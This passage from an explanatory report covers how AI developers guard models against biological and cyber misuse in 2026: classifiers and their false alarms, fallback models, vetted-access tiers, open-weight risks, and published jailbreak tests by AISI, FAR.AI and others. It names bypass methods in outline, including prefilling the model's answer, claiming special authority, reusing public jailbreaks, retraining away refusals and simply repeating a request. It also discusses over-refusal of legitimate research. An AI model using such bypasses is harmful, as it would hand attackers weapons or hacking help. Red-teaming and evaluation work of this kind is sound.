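Attackers can also try again. If a check catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 14 times has a 51% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>). But they will also set off about 13 alarms, far more than an ordinary user would by chance, which makes account review useful. Account review works less well for virologists, whose harmless questions may resemble dangerous ones every day. OpenAI calls enforcement against accounts a "coarse tool" in dual-use fields and accepts that it will catch some valuable work.

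Account review also requires records of what users do, which many businesses don't want their AI supplier to have. With Fable 5.1, an updated model, Anthropic announced a system that stores these records in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the customer's staff do any human review by default. This gives customers more privacy, but Anthropic has to rely on them to investigate their own users.

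### The safety margin in practice

A developer can reduce false alarms by making the classifier more accurate, raising the score at which it blocks a request, or allowing more kinds of request. Greater accuracy doesn't weaken protection, but raising the blocking score lets more harmful requests through. A fall in the number of blocked requests does not by itself show which change the developer made.

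Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5 because its tests showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate such uses from harmless ones. It says waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everybody, including people with no interest in biology.

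Anthropic then spent several weeks improving the classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on newly generated data. These changes cut the number of diverted biology requests by 85%. Anthropic expected people with everyday health questions, students and healthcare professionals to benefit most.

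Anthropic also checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement did not give a miss rate. The revision clearly made Fable 5 more useful. It is harder to tell whether the protection stayed as strong, although Anthropic attributes the improvement to the classifier's finer distinctions.

After the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension in June, Anthropic trained a cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding and debugging. By the launch of Fable 5.1 in September, the average session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had about 60% fewer interruptions from cybersecurity safeguards than under the previous rules. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that let the model search for software flaws, though not write exploits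 for them.

OpenAI accepted more false alarms in biology when it moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested both models with requests it thought they should refuse and others it considered harmless. Astra refused 82.9% of the first group, compared with 66.2% for Sol, and 4.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

False alarms can also interrupt work that has little to do with a dangerous subject. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the new safeguards might stop tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, including tasks an AI agent had been working on for a long time.

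### Falling back to a weaker model

In June, requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and by August blocked requests about biology went to Claude Opus 5. Rerouting means that a user whose harmless question is blocked still gets an answer, while an attacker gets help only from a less capable model. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI let users of its coding tool and ChatGPT retry a request on a less capable model.

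However, the fallback model's answer may be worse. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of how well AI agents complete tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, but the pass rate was 17.6% on those that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall score of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. Fallbacks also make a model difficult to evaluate, because testing it without safeguards measures a model that the public can't use, while the score with safeguards can change whenever the developer adjusts a classifier.

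Users can see when a fallback happens, but Fable 5 originally also had hidden limits on requests about developing frontier AI models. Anthropic explained this choice in a statement that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time, whereas a hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms.

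Many AI researchers objected, including some safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The company apologised and made the limits visible, so users could tell whether a poor answer came from Fable 5 or from a safeguard. It told Fortune (2026) that the change might lead to more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### Vetted users and the researchers' complaint

Safeguards often hinder the specialists who could make most use of a model's knowledge. Anthropic promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery, but the launch drew an immediate backlash when people learned that the model would divert questions about biological and chemical research, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Even after the August revision, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. OpenAI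 also accepts that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work.

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer vetted users looser safeguards through trusted access programmes. Anthropic said in the summer that it expected to block high-risk dual-use cyber work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company now runs separate verification programmes for life scientists and security teams, and both groups can apply for advanced capabilities on its latest restricted model. OpenAI has similar programmes. Before it admits an institution for biology research, it considers the institution's biosafety and security controls and how the institution intends to use the model. Vetted users are still monitored, and the most dangerous kinds of help remain blocked.

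OpenAI's standard safeguards withhold a great deal of help from professional security testers, and vetting can restore much of it without removing every limit. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed cybersecurity tasks under the standard safeguards and under Daybreak Blue, its tier for vetted defenders. The completion rate rose from 2.4% to 92% for writing code that demonstrates a flaw can be exploited, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for red-teaming computer systems. On a separate set of advanced requests, many of them outside the tier's intended scope, Astra completed only 3.5% even with vetted access.

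Vetting does not remove the risk of misuse, because somebody could steal a trusted user's account or the user could go beyond the approved work. OpenAI plans for both, and it requires individual members of its cyber programme to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

Trusted access also takes time to reach the people who need it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it, although the company was working with the government to admit others. OpenAI's biology programme accepts organisations but not individuals, so a qualified scientist working alone has to use the standard version.

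## What changes when anyone can download and alter the model?

Vetting, account bans and outside classifiers work because every request to the model passes through computers the developer controls. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, other people can run the model themselves. Amazon in the United States and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China all released powerful models this way in 2026.

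### What a downloaded copy leaves behind

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without outside classifiers and without risking a ban. If testers later find a serious jailbreak, the developer can fix its hosted service and release a better version, but it can't patch the copies people already have. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

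A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can still add classifiers and close accounts, but an attacker can look for a host that does neither. Running the largest models privately costs more because the attacker has to buy or rent specialised hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has roughly 3 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer.

Refusal training comes with the weights, but it mostly changes how the model responds to a request and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Further training or direct editing of the weights can therefore remove the refusals and keep the knowledge. AISI says that anyone who has the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Only one person needs the skill to do it, since they can share the altered copy. Davies reported in December 2025 that developers had made much less progress against attackers who could change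 the weights than against those who could only send requests to a closed model.

Some closed models have a related problem. Their developers offer fine-tuning, which lets a customer train a private version of the model on the customer's own examples, perhaps to teach it a company's writing style. The customer can therefore change the weights without ever receiving them. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then allowed customers to fine-tune, and found all of them vulnerable despite restrictions on the training data, though those models are now old. The developer keeps more control than it would after an open release, because it still runs the altered model and can put classifiers around it or withdraw it.

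### Tests of DeepSeek's models

An attacker who can remove a model's refusals doesn't need a jailbreak. But a jailbreak takes less skill, and it also works on a hosted copy whose weights the attacker can't alter.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own hosted service. The model refused every harmful request made directly, but three simple attacks succeeded on 98 to 100% of requests in every domain tested, including CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

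One of the three was a jailbreak for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, that somebody had posted on social media. It worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. Another attack used a claim of special authority and took about 45 minutes, and the third supplied the beginning of the model's answer and took about 150 minutes. Each of these two succeeded on 99.6% of requests. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the jailbreak tax was small.

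FAR.AI says a low-skill attacker could carry out these attacks, although its own researchers did the testing. That seems fair for the public jailbreak, which an attacker only had to copy. The result is weaker evidence of what open weights make unavoidable, because DeepSeek controlled the service and could have added classifiers, or at least trained the model against a jailbreak that was already public.

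The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had found a similar weakness in 2025. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US reference models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own computers, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The closed US models were available only through their developers, so safeguards outside the models may account for some of the gap. But the US group also included OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Developers can put more or less work into the refusals they ship with the weights.

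### Tests of Kimi models

In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard got two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to give advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), bdnews24's account of a BBC report, says the jailbroken models also produced ideas on other harmful subjects without being asked. Mindgard believed a compromised K2.6 could let hackers run code on the computers hosting it, which suggests the firm attacked a hosted version. The account gives no success rate and doesn't say whether the advice was accurate.

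Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27 and again a week later, but says it heard back only after the BBC contacted Moonshot in September. Moonshot then began an internal review. It said it welcomed outside scrutiny and that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests.

Both companies could be right, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused all of FAR.AI's direct requests and almost none of the disguised ones. FAR.AI found the same pattern in Moonshot's next flagship model in November. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when FAR.AI supplied the opening of its answer, using the same short text each time. A hosted service can stop users from writing any part of the model's answer. But anyone who runs the weights controls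 all the text the model reads, so the developer can't prevent this kind of attack.

For some cyber tasks, testers needed no jailbreak. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) first appeared on July 23, a few days before the planned release of the weights, so the two institutes must have tested a hosted version. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated company network. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When UK AISI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through hosts other than DeepSeek, the model occasionally refused a cyber task, but repeating the request got past the refusal.

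### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Because refusals are easy to remove, some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering hazardous material from its training data. An attacker who removes the refusals would then gain little of that knowledge.

In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models learned much less about the subject and were no worse at unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge, as an attacker might, by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with previous defences, which developers had added after the main training.

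The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. An attacker would have to find the right documents, but the model could then help interpret them. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it had learned.

Moonshot has since tried filtering on a frontier-scale model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training but kept its general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. If the score is the share of tasks solved, filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the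 model could still do most of the tasks. It also outperformed its predecessor.

Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking. A model can be a good chemistry tutor without training on text about particular pathogens, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filtered model still matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, from June, on three new cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

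### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make the safeguards harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues repeatedly simulated an attacker's retraining while training the model. After each simulated attack, they adjusted the original weights so that the safeguard would better survive the next one. The protection lasted through hundreds of steps of hostile retraining.

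In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this method and a similar one, and found that small changes to the attacker's training set-up could defeat defences that had looked durable. The developer has to guess in advance how people will attack, while the attacker has the finished model and can make unlimited attempts without being monitored. Tamper resistance may still deter some people by making the attack harder. But once one determined person succeeds and shares the altered model, everyone else can download it.

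### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't prevent tampering can still test how dangerous a tampered model would be. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports the results. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high risk in both fields. It was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but not by enough to change what attackers could do.

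This is a more useful test than measuring how often the original model refuses, because it assumes that the refusals will fail. But testers have to anticipate future attackers, who may have better tools and more time. And when new models are compared with existing open ones, each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any single model failing the test.

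Moonshot compares its models with closed ones too. It says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, Moonshot could publish a model as capable as Mythos 5 because Mythos 5 already exists, even though only vetted organisations could use it.

### How far behind are open models?

The best open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds the first public closed model to reach an open model's score on a general index of ability, and measures the lag as the number of days since that closed model's release. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses its own index of general ability. Barry used Epoch AI's index of cyber skills for a separate estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

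| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | About 8 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
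| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

Timing explains part of the spread. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Barry's estimate came out before that release.

The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers may, deliberately or not, train their models on material that resembles the public questions, so the shortest estimates could understate how far behind open models are. All of these figures also measure the lag from a closed model's public release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

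### Does the delay buy useful time?

On one view, open models limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. An attacker whose request Claude Fable 5 refuses can use the best open model instead, so Fable 5's safeguards withhold only the capabilities that the open model lacks. Writing for Lawfare in June, Uren (2026) argued that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate over access to Anthropic's Mythos models moot.

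Uren's argument was premature for the hardest cyber work. In July, UK AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to write exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Those models also completed 28.5 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. But Uren's argument became much stronger in November, when anyone could download a model that matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges. The restrictions on Mythos 5 had kept that level of skill from the general public for about five months.

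AISI treats such a delay as preparation time. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model without safeguards. How much this helps depends on how quickly the fixes reach users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore help attackers until people install it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the current surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

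Open models help defenders too. An organisation can use one to inspect its own software without sending the code to an AI company. Open models are also often cheaper to use, for attackers as well as defenders. AISI paid about $85 for a long simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The delay is probably less useful in biology. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in days, but developing a vaccine or improving disease surveillance usually takes longer than the three to eight months by which open models trail. AISI cautions against generalising from its cyber results to other capabilities, so the lag in biology could be shorter or longer.

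## How often have safeguards been bypassed in published tests?

Expert testers have often bypassed safeguards even on closed models, where the developer controls every layer of protection. This has taken them anywhere from minutes to many hours. Results also differ greatly between companies. In July 2026, the same 1,500 attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks against two leading models and none against two others.

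### Ten minutes and seven hours

By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. It also measured how long jailbreaking took, comparing two unnamed leading systems on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. For the other, released six months later, the expert had to invent a new attack and needed more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

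The newer defences made a universal jailbreak harder to find, but the two attacks worked about equally well once the expert had found them. An expert who spends a day developing an attack can pass it on to people who could not have developed it themselves, at least until the company notices and blocks it.

Two systems are too few to establish a trend. If different companies made them, some of the increase may reflect differences between the companies rather than the release dates. AISI found that some models could be bypassed with simple, widely available jailbreaks, while others released at about the same time took specialists many hours. The same model could be much harder to jailbreak for biology than for other subjects, and some models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

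Like Davies, AISI attributes these gaps mainly to companies' effort, and also to which models they chose to protect most. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

### Jailbreaks found before launch

The two most detailed public accounts of AISI's work in 2026 come from OpenAI, which gave the institute access to new models before release.

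OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes a universal jailbreak that took AISI six hours of expert work. The jailbreak obtained forbidden content on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks where the model worked as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

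Other outside experts attacked GPT-5.5. In biology, persistent attackers got the model itself to give forbidden help, but the safety reasoner, the slower of the two checks OpenAI runs outside the model, identified the most serious cases. OpenAI says that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from these campaigns, in both biology and cybersecurity. This is good evidence that the safeguards stop attacks the testers had already found, but weaker evidence that they would stop new ones.

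AISI tested GPT-5.6 in repeated rounds: it reported its jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and AISI attacked it again. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to the July launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and appeared to leave its hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

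AISI's testers had grey-box access, meaning they could see part of the system's inner workings. They could read the safety reasoner's written reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and they could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. This probably saved them a great deal of time, so an ordinary attacker without this access might need much longer than a few hours.

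For earlier tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes and versions of the model with some safeguards removed. It also switched off individual protections so that testers could examine the others separately. This is a good way to find weak components, but getting past one component under those conditions is easier than getting past the whole system.

GPT-5.6's safeguards did not obviously take more effort to break than GPT-5.5's. AISI took six hours to break GPT-5.5's and often only hours to break GPT-5.6's, although OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. These times are only roughly comparable, because OpenAI described extensive grey-box access only for GPT-5.6.

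### What OpenAI's automated search found

OpenAI also used software to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years.

OpenAI tested the best attack from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The attacker had to get past the safeguards throughout each task, which could involve hundreds of steps with software tools.

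| Condition | Tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, original safeguards on | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, improved safeguards on | 0% |

The first two rows show that the model kept almost all of its ability when jailbroken. The third shows that the original safeguards stopped most of the harmful work, although the attack sometimes succeeded. The final 0% applies only to this attack, which OpenAI had already studied and defended against.

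Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, with similar access to its inner workings. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. It also thinks some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, so it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

### The same attacks on four companies' models

AISI's results are hard to use for comparing companies because AISI tailored its attacks to each target and didn't name most of the systems. FAR.AI's July 2026 test used the same attacks on flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok.

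FAR.AI sent its attacks through the companies' interfaces for software developers. It used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running all 1,500 attacks on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested the attacks in three stages.

1. They tried every attack on eight requests in each domain. An attack had to succeed on at least four to go further in that domain.
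2. They tried the surviving attacks on 24 new requests in the domain, and again required success on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack that succeeded on at least 54 of them, or 75%, counted as a universal jailbreak.

An answer counted as a success only if it was relevant, gave practical help and contained enough of the harmful information the researchers were looking for. An attack that succeeded in several domains counted once in the totals below.

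| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For the two weaker models, the expert's variants were far more likely than the random ones to be universal jailbreaks. The shares were about 77% and 6.3% for Grok 4.5, and 46% and 1.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Somebody who knew which techniques usually work would have needed to try only a few variants to find a universal jailbreak.

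The counts may be too low. FAR.AI's staff checked a sample of 600 answers by hand and found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes but had wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes.

The $14,000 figure is an estimated minimum, and the true cost could be far higher. Finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random variants doesn't prove that none exists. If each variant had a 0.3% chance of being one, a batch of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.997<sup>1000</sup>). But the result does make a rate much above 0.3% unlikely, and Timm and colleagues used such limits to estimate the least an attacker would probably have to spend.

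All the costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating market prices. On this measure, the best-protected models were more than 100 times as expensive to break as the least protected.

Because attackers can switch models, FAR.AI argues that the safety of the whole field depends heavily on the weakest capable model within their reach.

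### Differences between versions and domains

FAR.AI also tested the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks for either. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layered defences at both companies. Anthropic deployed its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced its layered defences with ChatGPT Agent two months later.

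SpaceXAI's progress was less even. The expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, however, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall for Grok 4.5.

Grok 4.5 was cheapest to break in cybersecurity, where random search could find a universal jailbreak for an average of $24. The overall figure is higher, at $58, partly because it counts an attack only once even if it works in several domains. None of the attacks reached the 75% threshold for Grok 4.5 in biology, although *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a $58 attack as extracting harmful information in every domain tested. That description may still be true of individual answers.

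AISI found universal jailbreaks for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but FAR.AI found none for either. FAR.AI's attacks were static, whereas AISI's experts could adapt theirs and, at least for GPT-5.6, could see why an attempt had failed. Fable 5 got a perfect score in July, although Amazon's researchers had bypassed its safeguards on a narrower task in June.

In February 2026, Davies and colleagues at AISI published an automated attack that improves itself by repeatedly querying its target system.

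Cisco reported attack success rates of up to 88% in a biology test that gave the attacker five turns. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

### Anthropic's bug bounties

In February 2025, Anthropic announced the results of a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, for the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that obtained detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype also refused a great many harmless requests, which made it easier to defend than a system that customers could use.

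Anthropic then put a less restrictive version online for a week as a public challenge with eight levels. More than 300 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000 in total.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported on the replacement system, which used less compute. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, red-teamers found no jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. No one matched the attackers' success in the 2025 challenge, even though the newer system refused far fewer harmless requests than the first prototype.

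Anthropic's test defined success strictly. A jailbreak that worked on seven of the eight questions would have failed, but the same 87.5% success rate would comfortably pass FAR.AI's threshold. The bounty's 1,700 hours are a total for many people of varying skill, so they can't be compared directly with the seven hours one AISI expert worked.

### GPT-6 Astra's refusal rates

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, OpenAI added results for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

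| Share of jailbreak attempts that the model withstood | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe risk | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The table exaggerates how much safer the product became. OpenAI created the prompts by having other AI models try to jailbreak its earlier models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly on them. It also tested each model without the outside classifiers that protect it in normal use. GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.8% result therefore doesn't mean its users could get dangerous biology help 94% of the time.

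Astra's high scores are more informative, though some of the improvement could come from training on similar attacks. OpenAI tried to check for this by taking half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training. Astra also did better than earlier models against a different set of attackers that adapted over several turns. In that test, OpenAI counted a defence as successful only if the model withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed.

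The cheaper models had noticeably weaker safeguards. About 26% of the high-risk biology attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Luna, compared with 2.7% against Astra. Luna also tends to refuse more broadly, including when requests are legitimate, and OpenAI suspects this raised some of its scores.

OpenAI then attacked Astra with its full safeguards in place. Jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development. New searches found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them.

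Four private organisations also looked for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden behaviour in Astra without making it much less capable. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which layer had blocked each attempt. This is the best result from outside testers for any recent OpenAI model. But the system card reports no AISI test of Astra's safeguards, so it is unclear whether AISI, which broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round, would also have failed.

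### A setback in GPT-6.2

Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17. During development, OpenAI found that it and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account and describes the problem as partly mitigated.

Outside testers found a related weakness in biology. SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It tested one early version with the external biology classifiers switched off to see what the model itself would refuse. That version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, although earlier models had refused such requests in the same kind of test.

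SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task. Versions with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so an ordinary user would probably never have noticed the weakness. Without the update, though, the model would have refused little of what an attacker asked after getting past the classifiers.

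SecureBio made these requests directly, so the result concerns a missing layer of protection and not a successful jailbreak of the finished product.

### The record by developer, domain and date

The table lists the main results for closed models by date of publication.

| Tester | Date | Model | Domain | Access | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty hunters | February 2025 | Claude with prototype classifiers | CBRN | Invited testers | Over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
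| Public challenge | February 2025 | Claude with revised classifiers | Chemical | Open to anyone | About 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak |
| AISI | Late 2025 | Unnamed earlier system | Biology | Not stated | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| AISI | Late 2025 | Unnamed later system | Biology | Not stated | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's red-teamers | January 2026 | Claude with newer classifiers | CBRN | Invited testers | Over 1,700 hours | No universal jailbreak |
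| AISI | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | Not stated | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak; final fix unverified |
| AISI | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Grey-box | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| FAR.AI | July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | CBRNE and cyber | Developer interface | 1,500 static attacks | 448 universal jailbreaks |
| FAR.AI | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CBRNE and cyber | Developer interface | 1,500 static attacks | 249 universal jailbreaks |
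| FAR.AI | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | CBRNE and cyber | Developer interface | 1,500 static attacks each | No universal jailbreak |
| Four private organisations | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Mainly cyber | Grey-box | Not stated | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest published results, mainly because their models did much better than Grok and Gemini when FAR.AI tested them all with the same attacks. OpenAI has the most named bypasses in the table's 2026 entries, but that is partly because it publishes what outside testers find. A company that published nothing would have fewer bypasses on record, even if its safeguards were no better.

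Biology is generally better protected than cybersecurity. The universal jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were for cyber requests. Grok 4.5 withstood FAR.AI's biology attacks but was cheapest to break in cyber. AISI suggests that a subject with fewer harmless uses is easier to defend, because a developer can block more requests without disrupting legitimate work. Some companies have also built extra monitors that cover only biology.

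Safeguards on the best-protected models have improved since 2024, though not steadily. That year, a publicly known jailbreak could still bypass a leading system's safeguards in ten minutes. AISI was still bypassing OpenAI's cyber safeguards within hours in mid-2026, and resistance to jailbreaks rose sharply in GPT-6 Astra but fell during the development of GPT-6.2.

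## How far can the published bypass rates be trusted and compared?

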